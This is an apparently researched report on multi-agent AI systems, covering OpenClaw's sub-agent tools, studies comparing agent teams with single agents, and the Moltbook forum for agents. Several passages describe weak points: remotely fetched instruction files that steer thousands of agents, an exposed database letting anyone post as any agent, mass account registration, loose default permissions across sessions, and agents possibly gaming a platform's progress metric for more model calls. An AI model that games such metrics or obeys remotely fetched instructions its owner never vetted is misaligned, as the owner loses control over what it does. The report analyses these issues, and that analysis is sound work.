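Claude Code already lets agents talk to each other. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes two tools, one for listing the sessions an agent can reach and one for sending them messages. If one agent's change breaks what an agent in another session is building, the first can warn the second without being asked. The receiving agent learns that the message comes from another session. The message cannot serve as the user's approval for an action, and the receiving session's permission rules still apply.

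This is coordination, and it doesn't require open code. But all the sessions belong to one user, so the feature doesn't connect strangers' agents. That limit is a product decision, since a company can connect different customers' agents without opening its code, as Chirper had already done on its own platform.

OpenClaw's lead in features was also short. On 25 February Willison named control from a phone and scheduled work as the main attractions of programs like OpenClaw. He noted that Claude Code had no documented way to schedule work, then added an update saying that Anthropic had announced scheduled tasks for its sibling product Cowork that same day. By August, Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* called OpenClaw's functions "ubiquitous". OpenClaw may therefore have succeeded in January largely because it offered convenient features first. Its independence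 could have helped, since a lone programmer can release something risky that a large company would hold back, but he could have done so with closed code too.

### What would be missing without open code?

If Steinberger had released OpenClaw as a free but closed program with the same features, skill format and choice of models, Moltbook could still have opened in January, because joining it takes only an agent that can read a web page and run commands. Owners could still have shared skills, timers would have started their agents just as often, and the posts would probably have looked much the same.

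If the code had been closed, the differences would have appeared later. Tencent and Xiaomi would have had to make a deal with Steinberger or build their own program. When he joined OpenAI, users would have had only his word that the program would continue to support rival models. Outsiders would have found it harder to distinguish an agent's choices from its developer's defaults.

Agents from different owners could meet because capable models were cheap enough to leave running and the agents could follow the same text files. Open code made it easier for others to build on OpenClaw and harder for any one company to shut it down, but it is too strong to say that openness made these ecosystems possible.

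## How do agents hand work to one another, and when does a team beat a single agent?

An OpenClaw agent can start other agents and give each part of a job. OpenClaw's developers wrote the tools for this, the model decides when to use them, and one owner pays for all the agents. Researchers can test whether this designed coordination helps by giving the same job to one agent and to a team.

### One job, three agents

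Suppose an owner asks whether switching electricity supplier would save money. This involves two independent tasks: working out from the mailbox how much electricity the household used last year, and collecting current tariffs from suppliers' websites. The lead agent, which received the owner's message, could do both in turn, but instead it gives each task to a sub-agent, an agent run that another agent starts for a limited task.

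The lead first calls sessions_list to see which sessions it can access and whether each is queued, running, finished or failed. One from last month is about the household's bills, so the lead reads it with sessions_history. By default, that tool leaves out tool results and cuts long passages to 4,000 characters, so the lead gets the conversation about the bills but not the bills themselves.

The lead then calls sessions_spawn twice. According to OpenClaw, a sub-agent normally starts with an isolated context, so it receives the task the lead wrote but none of the lead's conversation with the owner. If the owner mentioned an hour ago that the lodger is moving out in March, a sub-agent receives that fact only if the lead included it in the task. The lead can also start a sub-agent with a full copy of the lead's transcript, which prevents such omissions but uses more tokens.

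Each call returns a receipt at once, and the sub-agents run in the background. The lead has nothing to do until they finish, so it ends its turn by calling sessions_yield. If the owner then adds that the electricity must be renewable, the lead passes this on with sessions_send. Because the tariff agent is still working, the message joins its current run instead of starting a second one. OpenClaw labels the message as coming from another session so that the tariff agent's model does not process it as something the owner typed.

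When a sub-agent finishes, the lead receives its report as a new message. The message contains only what the sub-agent wrote at the end, but the lead can open the transcript if a figure looks wrong. The lead then combines the two reports and answers the owner.

The isolation covers only what OpenClaw loads at the start. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can list, read and message nearly all sessions on the same Gateway, including those of other agents and users. A sub-agent can usually list sessions and read their history too, so the tariff agent could open the lead's conversation and find out about the lodger. An owner who wants to keep the agents separate has to narrow these permissions.

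OpenClaw's defaults were stricter in January 2026, when sub-agents could not start their own sub-agents and an owner's separate agents could not message each other until the owner allowed it. Now sub-agents can nest five levels deep. If every agent started two more, one request would produce 62 sub-agents (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), although OpenClaw also limits how many run at once.

### Three ways to arrange a team

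The electricity job uses a lead agent with workers. CrewAI, an open-source framework for building teams of agents, calls this arrangement its hierarchical mode. A manager agent assigns the tasks and reviews the results. Only the lead sees the whole job, so it can notice when two reports contradict each other. But everything has to pass through its context, and if it misunderstands the owner, all the workers will work from the same misunderstanding.

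In the second arrangement, peers exchange messages. AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft, treats a job as a conversation among agents, who can answer and criticise each other. Any agent can correct any other, but each has to read a great deal. Among n peers there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible channels, since each of the n agents can talk to n − 1 others and each channel joins two of them. Ten peers have 45 channels and twenty have 190, while a lead with nine workers needs only nine. For small teams the difference disappears. Three peers have three channels, and so does a lead with three workers.

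The third arrangement is a shared board, where agents post work and pick it up without addressing anyone in particular. MetaGPT comes close to this by giving agents the job titles of a software company, such as product manager, architect and engineer. They publish documents to a common pool, and each agent takes the kinds of document its role requires. It differs from a full task board in that the agents don't choose their own jobs. Agents can join or leave a board easily, but two may take the same job unless the software reserves it for one. There may also be nobody to check whether the pieces fit together.

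### Agents with different owners

OpenClaw's session tools connect agents on the same Gateway, so a household's agent needs another way to reach an agent run by its electricity supplier. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for this. Google published it in April 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation.

An agent that offers a service through A2A publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its abilities, its address and how callers must identify themselves. The household's agent reads the supplier's card and asks for a quote. The supplier's agent opens a task, gives it an identifier and marks it as waiting for input because it needs a postcode. Once it has the postcode, it marks the task completed and returns the quote as an "artifact", the protocol's word for a finished product. Neither agent has to reveal its prompt, memory or tools.

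Two agents could do all this by email. A2A adds a common format for requests and a status that both sides can check, so a program can tell a refusal from a delay. It doesn't ensure that the quote is good, because the supplier's agent probably has instructions to sell the supplier's tariffs, whereas the household's two sub-agents worked towards one owner's goal. The supplier also wrote the card that describes its agent.

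### The arithmetic of a long job

Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If mistakes are independent and a single one spoils the result, the chance of success is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Splitting the steps among three agents doesn't change the chance of getting every step right, but it adds two handoffs. If each handoff preserves everything important 98% of the time, the chance of success falls to 57.5%. The team would break even if its agents got each step right 95.4% of the time instead of 95%. If handoffs worked only 90% of the time, the agents would need to get each step right 97% of the time.

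A checking agent makes a bigger difference. Suppose it examines every step, catches 80% of the mistakes and never rejects correct work, and the worker redoes a rejected step once. A step now fails if the checker misses the mistake or the second attempt also goes wrong:

$$0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.012$$

Over ten steps, the chance of success rises from 60% to 89%, while the number of model calls roughly doubles, from 10 to about 20. A design that uses fewer calls checks only the final result and repeats the whole job once if it finds a mistake. With the same 80% detection rate, this succeeds 79% of the time and takes about 14 calls on average.

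Detection rates like these are too high if the checker runs on the same model as the worker, since it will tend to miss the same errors. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, multiply a checker's detection rate by one minus its dependence on the worker. With a dependence of 0.6, the 80% detection rate falls to 32%. Checking every step then raises the chance of success only to 70%, and still doubles the cost.

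So far the arithmetic gives little reason to split a job at all. The reason, in Anchan and Sen's model, is that agents make more mistakes as their context fills up. They imagine an agent reconciling a ledger, where the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions. An agent that keeps going fails on 5% by the 22nd transaction and on 19% by the hundredth. A fresh agent can take over from a 300-token summary, but each handoff carries about a 2% risk of failure. If a new agent takes over every five transactions, these values give the following chances of finishing without a mistake:

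| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |

The values are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also ran a ledger task with a real model. They measured how its accuracy fell as the context grew and how much each handoff lowered performance. From these measurements, they predicted that five-step agents would overtake a single agent at a depth of 10 steps. The five-step agents outperformed the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and their success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. Anchan and Sen did not test tasks shorter than 20 steps, so they did not test the predicted crossover.

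This is a good argument for a fresh context but a weaker one for a team, because a single agent can also summarise its work and start again from the summary. OpenClaw's compaction already does this, with much the same risk that the summary leaves out something important.

### What teams gained and lost

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools and prompts for every arrangement. They compared single agents with four kinds of team: teams with a lead, teams of peers, hybrids with a lead whose workers could also message each other, and teams whose agents worked independently before a final step joined their answers without comparing them. The table gives average success rates. The last column shows the change relative to the single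 agent, from the worst kind of team to the best.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (lead) | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | 34.7% (peers) | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | 66.4% (peers) | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | −19% to +2% |
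| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −70% to −39% |

Only the first and last rows show a large effect for every kind of team. The two programming benchmarks used just 20 tasks each, so each result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The small loss on SWE-bench Verified could therefore be due to chance.

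The execution traces suggest why finance and Minecraft had such different results. To analyse a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. A single agent worked through the sources one at a time and covered fewer of them. In Minecraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move the stone into place and craft the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third agent did any necessary work.

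It is unclear whether the single agents had as much compute as the teams. Kim and colleagues state that they matched the total budget, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But they also report that teams with a lead averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2, and elsewhere they put the teams' token budgets at 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's. Their configuration also limited a single agent to 10 iterations, while it allowed three peers 27 in total (three rounds of three iterations each) and three workers under a lead up to 45.

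If the teams used more compute, their losses in Minecraft look even worse, and their gain in finance is less impressive because a single agent with four times as many turns might also have read more filings.

Larger teams also use more tokens, and past some size, adding agents stops helping. Among teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, while total use kept rising as teams grew. This does not establish that teams of eight built the best applications.

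Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents bring diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but they call it their most robust result, and the statistical support is weaker than that. The coefficient that expresses the rule, which combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, falls short of conventional significance after either of their two corrections. The coefficient that survives their strictest test is the one for the single agent's score, which by itself shows only that teams tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well. The WorkBench result also goes against the rule, since the single agent was at 62.9% and peers still improved on it slightly.

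They also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | Single agent | Best of four teams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The strongest single agent gained least from working in a team, as the rule predicts. But the comparison favours teams because it uses the best of four, picked after seeing the scores, and GPT-5.2's gain was three questions on a 100-question benchmark. Kim and colleagues' formula for choosing an arrangement had picked the right one in 87% of earlier held-out cases, but for each of these three models it picked the hybrid, which was never the best.

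### Equal budgets

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on two sets of questions, using four models. They gave single agents and teams the same cap on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning before it answers. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as a building's architect, then the architect's birthplace, then the river that runs through that place.

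With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team, a debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens they were nearly equal, at 42.6% for the single agent and 42.3% for a team with specialised roles. Teams led clearly only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Some individual models were exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, for example, debate scored 47.0% on the harder set and the standard single agent scored 41.9%.

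Tran and Kiela explain the general result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the notes it summarises, so an ideal reader would always do at least as well with the notes.

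The theorem depends on two conditions that often fail in practice. The first is that the single agent makes full use of its context. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing words in the context with random ones. The single agent still led with 30% of the words replaced, but a team that worked in sequence did better with 70% replaced. The second condition is that all the information starts out in C. In the electricity job, the tariff agent brings back facts from websites that the lead has never seen. A single agent could visit the same websites, but then the comparison depends on time and budget, and the theorem does not settle it. Tran and Kiela's agents worked only on text, without tools.

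Kim and colleagues tested agents with tools but may not have equalised the compute, while Tran and Kiela controlled the thinking budget but left out tools. The large gain in financial analysis could therefore come from the division of labour, extra compute, or both.

How a team divides the work also matters. Anchan and Sen describe a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues of six frameworks that design teams automatically. Asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer beat all six in almost every case, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But on one task with a very long context, a division of labour designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Someone who understands a task can apparently divide it far better than a general-purpose framework can.

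### How teams fail

The best-known catalogue of failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). Experts first derived 14 types of failure by reading records of teams at work, and a language model then labelled a larger set of records, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026). *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an early version covered five frameworks and 150 tasks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports a later total of 1,642 records from seven frameworks.

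The catalogue sorts failures into three groups. System design failures include ignoring the task specification. Misalignment between agents includes withholding information and failing to ask for clarification. Verification failures include stopping too early and approving a wrong result. Many of these failures aren't specific to teams, since a single agent can also ignore its instructions or stop too early. A count of failed team runs can't show that a single agent would have done better on the same tasks.

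Handoffs are where teams have problems of their own. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists four kinds of failure, all of which could occur in the electricity job:

- **Data gap:** the lead forgets to mention the lodger.
- **Referential drift:** "the old tariff" means last year's tariff to one agent and the current one to another.
- **Signal corruption:** 3,200 kilowatt-hours in the bills become 2,300 in the report.
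- **Capability gap:** the lead asks the tariff agent to log in to a website for which it has no password.

More communication does not automatically fix such problems. Kim and colleagues found coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, in 1.8% of cases with a lead, 3.2% with peers and 12.4% with the hybrid. But agents forgot established facts in 8.3% of cases with a lead, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. A lead that assembles the results can apparently restore what a worker left out.

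Agents can also talk each other out of a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecast in which agents criticised each other's estimates and a correct minority view disappeared. In another forecast, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

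Kim and colleagues estimate from execution traces how much extra work coordination failures cause. They report that independent agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, and that a lead agent reduces this to 4.4. The 17.2 figure does not mean that 17 times as many tasks failed. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models will not be enough to eliminate these failures and that teams also need good organisation. This is plausible for handoffs, because even an excellent model cannot use a fact that another agent didn't pass on. But some failures clearly come from weak models. *MASLab* (2025) examined the AgentVerse framework running on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model. On two of three test sets, more than half of the failures occurred because the model didn't format its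 output as required. Stronger models should make far fewer of these mistakes.

### Open laboratories for agents

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the team and the task. By contrast, *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) presents two open-source platforms on which agents would organise joint research themselves.

On ClawdLab, agents form laboratories. The software restricts each agent to its role, and other agents have to criticise its claims in a structured way. A principal investigator then checks the submitted work with external tools, such as a scientific database or a computing service. Approval by other agents does not count as evidence. By the arithmetic above, external tools are the right kind of checker, because a database does not share a language model's blind spots. But they can check only what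 can be looked up or computed, so they could confirm that a calculation is correct but probably not that the question was worth asking.

Beach.Science has less structure. Agents with different configurations meet in a public space, take up research opportunities they come across, and contribute computational analyses. They can use role templates and shared skills. The platform gives more model calls to agents that demonstrate scientific progress. Whether this encourages real progress depends on how the platform measures it, since agents could earn calls by producing whatever scores well.

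Weidener and colleagues call both platforms research prototypes under active development. They say they evaluate the designs against principles drawn from their own review of OpenClaw and Moltbook. This can show whether the platforms follow those principles, but not whether agents make discoveries on them. To find that out, someone would have to give a single agent the same tools and budget as a laboratory, and have outside experts judge the findings without knowing which produced them.

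## How does Moltbook bring separately owned agents together?

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit, where agents with different owners post, comment and vote. It does not give them a common task. Moltbook's operators publish the instructions for joining as a skill, like those that owners share on ClawHub.

### From the owner's message to the first reply

Suppose the owner of the agent that criticised the poem about the sea sends the agent to Moltbook on 30 January. Willison reports that the homepage gave owners a sentence to pass on to their agents, with a request to follow the instructions in a file called skill.md and the file's address. The agent fetches the file and finds commands for copying that file and three others to the owner's machine, and for registering, reading, posting, commenting and creating forums.

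An agent registers with one call to Moltbook's API, the interface through which programs use the site. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this call requires no authentication. The agent receives a claim link for its owner and an API key, a secret string that identifies its account in later requests. The owner then posts a message on X to prove that the agent is theirs.

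Moltbook later required the owner to confirm an email address as well. A log on the website of ChatBotKit, which sells software for building agents, records a visit to Moltbook by an agent whose owner had not completed these steps. The agent tried to upvote five posts and publish one of its own, but Moltbook refused every request. The agent saved its draft to a file for later.

The last step is a new entry in the agent's HEARTBEAT.md. In the January version, if at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch Moltbook's checklist, follow it and save the time. OpenClaw's timer may wake the agent every 30 minutes, but the four-hour wait limits it to six Moltbook visits a day. The agent fetches a new copy of the checklist on each visit, so the site's operators can change the instructions for thousands of agents without contacting any owner.

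On its first visit our agent posts a poem, and a stranger's agent comments on it. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for looking at comments on one's own posts, so the agent might never see the comment unless something else led it back, such as a reminder it had written to itself. In another log from ChatBotKit, an agent with the newer instructions found five unread notifications on two of its posts, replied to two commenters on one of the posts and marked the notifications as read.

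### Submolts, votes, karma and the feed

Any agent on Moltbook can create a topic forum, called a submolt. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 5,400 submolts with posts between 27 January and 9 March, but half had no more than two posts. One submolt, m/general, held 63.4% of all posts. They also examined 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instructions, in which every posting example posted to "general".

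Spam was another cause of m/general's large share of posts. Automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens made up 64.1% of the posts there. But *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) removed such spam from an earlier set of posts and found that 66% of the remaining posts were still in m/general. The default in the examples therefore seems to have mattered even without the spam.

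When an agent visits Moltbook, it gets a feed of posts ranked by score. It can also follow accounts and read a separate feed of their posts. Since an agent reads only a small part of the site, the ranking largely determines which unfamiliar agents it encounters.

Scores come from upvotes and downvotes, and each account also has a reputation score called karma. Agents rarely downvote posts: Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes on posts and more than 3.1 million upvotes. The account with the most karma had about 235,000 points but only four posts. No post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so at one point per upvote, four posts could have earned at most 31,432. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the rest came from outside normal participation. Deleted posts or popular comments might account for some of it, but karma is a poor guide to how much an agent contributes.

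### What the site decides for its agents

Moltbook's instructions cover when an agent should return, what it should do first and how freely it should post. Early versions included the advice to "be the friend who shows up". An agent that visits regularly and greets newcomers may therefore be following instructions, in which case the pattern isn't emergent by the definition used here.

Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the instructions and compared the site before and after each one:

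| Date in 2026 | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | At most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new submolt in an agent's first 24 hours | Actions on an agent's first day: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Cryptocurrency posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
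| 25 February | A puzzle before posts become public; looser rules on following | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About 1 March | A new checklist, with replies to comments on one's own posts first | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 |

They conclude that "agent behavior is downstream of three markdown files", meaning the site's instruction files. This is probably true of when agents visit, but the before-and-after figures are weaker evidence than they look.

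After the ban on cryptocurrency promotion, posts promoting cryptocurrency in m/general fell by 83%. But their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that other posts fell by about 79%. Since other posts fell almost as much, the ban can explain only a little of the drop in cryptocurrency promotion.

The limits on new agents also don't match how those agents behaved. New agents made about 29 comments on their first day before 8 February and about 0.4 afterwards. A limit of 20 comments can't explain a drop to 0.4. New agents also averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, despite a supposed limit of three. On 11 and 12 February the site was full of accounts that posted in bulk, while comments across the site fell below 10,000 a day, so the new accounts may have been of a different kind from the earlier ones.

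The March checklist also included an instruction to upvote everything the agent "genuinely" enjoyed. The share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly. Zerhoudi and colleagues used the date of the archived copy to separate before from after, and the data ended only four days later, too soon to tell whether agents would follow the instruction.

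Owners can replace the site's schedule and checklist. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave their OpenClaw agents a custom seven-step checklist. A timer started the agents every 20 minutes, and each completed about 400 sessions in a week. The researchers restarted some failed sessions by hand. Their agents looked like any other accounts to the other agents on the forum.

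### A test that humans are supposed to fail

When Moltbook opened, it could not check whether a post came from an agent. In February it added a test meant to keep humans out. Before a post becomes public, the agent has to solve an arithmetic problem about lobsters, written in deliberately garbled text, within a time limit.

*aCAPTCHA* (2026) explains the reasoning behind a similar test. One party generates a dense technical passage with a question that requires reasoning, and the other has to answer quickly. A human would run out of time, because people read only about five tokens per second, and a simple script would not understand the question. The passage has to be new each time, since the method is public.

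Passing such a test is good evidence that a capable language model was available when the answer was due. It doesn't show who wrote the post, who decided to publish it, or whether an agent acted unprompted. A person can write a post, use a script to send the puzzle to a model, and submit the model's answer. An agent can also solve the puzzle itself and then publish a poem its owner dictated.

The test had little success against spam either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% in the week before 25 February to 15.6% in the week after, and the share still waiting for verification rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. But 60.3% of posts from the earlier week were already marked as verified, so some version of the test was probably in use before that date. The same update also loosened the rules on following, so the rise in spam can't be attributed to the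 test alone.

### From the launch to Meta

Matt Schlicht, the head of Octane AI, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, he said he had written none of the code himself. His own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, built the site at his direction. Mediafax's *Moltbook*, which relays an NBC News interview, reports that Schlicht also left most of the daily running to this agent, which welcomed newcomers, made announcements, deleted spam and banned accounts. Within a week, he said, more than 37,000 agents had used the site and over a million people had visited it to watch.

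Spam soon became a much larger problem. Chen and colleagues collected posts on 9 February and again a week later. Of the 57,113 posts from 9 February, Moltbook had deleted 89% by the second collection. Most of the deleted posts matched keywords for creating cryptocurrency tokens.

On 10 March Meta confirmed that it had bought Moltbook, the site from which agents fetch their checklist, for an undisclosed price. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. A Meta spokesperson spoke of "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". ABP Live's *Meta Buys Moltbook* links the purchase to Meta's existing work on AI assistants and characters.

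Agents still use Moltbook, but apparently at a much slower pace than in its first weeks. At the time of the purchase, the site claimed about 2 million posts and over 13 million comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), in the version revised on 7 October, analyses over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. If the two counts are comparable, the forum gained 13 million comments in its first six weeks and only about 6 million in the months after.

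### How many agents are there?

Headlines have put Moltbook's population in the millions, while researchers have usually studied tens of thousands of agents, or more recently over 100,000. The figures differ mainly because they measure different things.

Some of the counts below come from an exposed database that the security company Wiz reported in early February. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* gives the registration total from about the same time. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts only agents in the 100 largest submolts.

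| Date in 2026 | What was counted | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Registered agents | 32,912 | Moltbook's homepage, in Willison |
| About 1 February | Registered agents | Over 1.4 million | Afisha Daily |
| Early February | Registered agents | 1.5 million | Wiz |
| Early February | Human owners | About 17,000 | Wiz |
| 27 January to 6 February | Agents that posted | 32,644 | Chen and colleagues |
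| Mid-February | Registered agents | Over 2.8 million | Chen and colleagues |
| 27 January to 18 February | Agents that posted or commented in the 100 largest submolts | 47,379 | Dube and colleagues |
| 27 January to 9 March | Agents that posted | 120,811 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| 27 January to 9 March | X accounts linked to agents as owners | 106,916 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| 6 June | Registered agents | 2,895,874 | Moltbook's homepage |
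| 6 June | Human-verified agents | 206,839 | Moltbook's homepage |
| 7 October (revised paper) | Active agents | About 185,000 | De Marzo, Marin and Garcia |

Moltbook's number of registered agents is a count of accounts created on the site, so it isn't evidence of how many agents use it. The security researcher Gal Nagli says he registered 500,000 accounts with a single OpenClaw agent, more than a third of the total that Afisha Daily reported.

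A human-verified agent is one that somebody has claimed. In June, about 7% of registered agents were human-verified. That is a reasonable upper limit on the share of agents with a willing owner, but some verified agents may never have posted, and a person with several X accounts could claim several agents. Verification also doesn't establish who writes the posts.

The database finding works out at about 88 agents per owner. A typical owner may have had far fewer, because a few people with scripts could have created most of the accounts. In the later data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, 99.99% of the linked X accounts had exactly one agent. They infer that there were no "bot farms", or large groups of accounts run by one operator. But one person can have many X accounts, so the data don't rule out bot farms. The median linked account had no followers, and 71.1% had neither a profile picture nor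 a description. The counts of 17,000 owners and 106,916 X accounts come from different dates, so growth may explain part of the gap between them.

The number of agents that posted is the best of these measures for studying behaviour, because it counts only accounts that did something. By 9 March, about one in 23 registered agents had posted. Similarly, The Decoder reports on a dataset with nearly 39,000 active authors from a site that claimed more than 2.6 million agents.

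Even this number depends on when researchers collected the posts. For 10 to 16 February, Chen and colleagues found only 6,926 authors, because they collected posts after the mass deletion. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who had been collecting continuously, counted 68,629 new agents in the week after 8 February. Most of the difference is probably spam accounts. Daily peaks also depend on when the posts were collected. Dube and colleagues found that the number of active agents peaked at 12,029 on 31 January, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found a peak of 33,790 on 11 February, during the flood of bulk posts.

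## How much of the activity on Moltbook do humans direct?

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), by Ning Li of Tsinghua University, is the most detailed attempt to work out whether humans or agents were behind Moltbook's posts. A post looks the same whether an owner dictated it or an agent chose to write it, so Li looked at the timing of posts and concluded that humans had driven the stories that made Moltbook famous. However, the paper's evidence supports a much weaker conclusion than the one in its abstract.

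### How humans influence what appears

The least direct way owners influence their agents is through configuration files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that these files determine an agent's beliefs, manner and topics, making the agent "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". But the paper acknowledges that some owners give their agents a lot of latitude.

An owner can also tell an agent to post. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes an agent new to Moltbook, which wrote that its owner had told it to post while he scrolled through his own feeds.

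People can also post without using an agent. Posting takes a few commands and the agent's API key, and Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* notes that nothing stops a person from typing the commands. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, posted as an agent in the site's first week by copying the commands from the instructions for agents. For a few days, the exposed database also let anyone post as any agent on the site.

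One person can also run many accounts. In the first version of the study, Li found that 31% of agents had names that fit a batch, such as the 167 agents called "coalition_node" plus a number. Some batches are probably accidental. One of the largest was 125 agents named some variant of "Gpt", which many owners could have thought of independently.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, found that several of the most popular viral screenshots of Moltbook were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Stewart told Fortune (2026) that in some other posts, an AI wrote the text but a human guided the topic.

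Some descriptions of the site ignore this middle category. Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agents for businesses, said that on Moltbook "nothing happens without explicit human direction", in an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026). But a heartbeat can start an agent, which can then criticise a stranger's poem without anyone telling it to. At the other extreme, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes there are "no human users in the interaction loop", which Rogers's post disproves. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful and states that the accounts were not verified as non-human. However, one account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, which suggests automation.

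### A test based on timing

A heartbeat wakes an agent at fixed intervals, whereas a person may prompt it at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted, using the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between its posts:

$$CoV = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the intervals}}{\text{mean interval}}$$

Li classifies agents by the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between their posts, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Li labels agents with a CoV below 0.5 autonomous and those with a CoV above 1.0 human-influenced. Suppose two agents each post five times in 16 hours. The first posts at intervals of 4, 3.5, 4.5 and 4 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the CoV is about 0.09 and Li would label the agent autonomous. The second posts at intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. The mean is again 4 hours,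 but the standard deviation is 5.8, so the CoV is about 1.44 and Li would label the agent human-influenced.

The first version of the study, from 7 February, covered 22,020 agents over ten days and classified the 7,807 that had posted at least three times. The latest version covers 55,932 agents over fourteen days and classifies the 9,838 that had posted at least five times.

| CoV | Li's class | First version | Latest version |
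|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 16.2% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 27.0% | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 9.8% | 16.9% |

Between the two versions, the autonomous share fell from 26.5% to 15.3% and the human-influenced share rose from 36.8% to 54.8%. This was partly because some agents looked regular over ten days but not over fourteen, so the length of observation affects how an agent is classified.

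These percentages also cover only the agents that Li could classify, which leaves out the 82% that posted fewer than five times. About 10% of all agents in the data count as human-influenced and about 3% as autonomous.

### What else makes an agent irregular?

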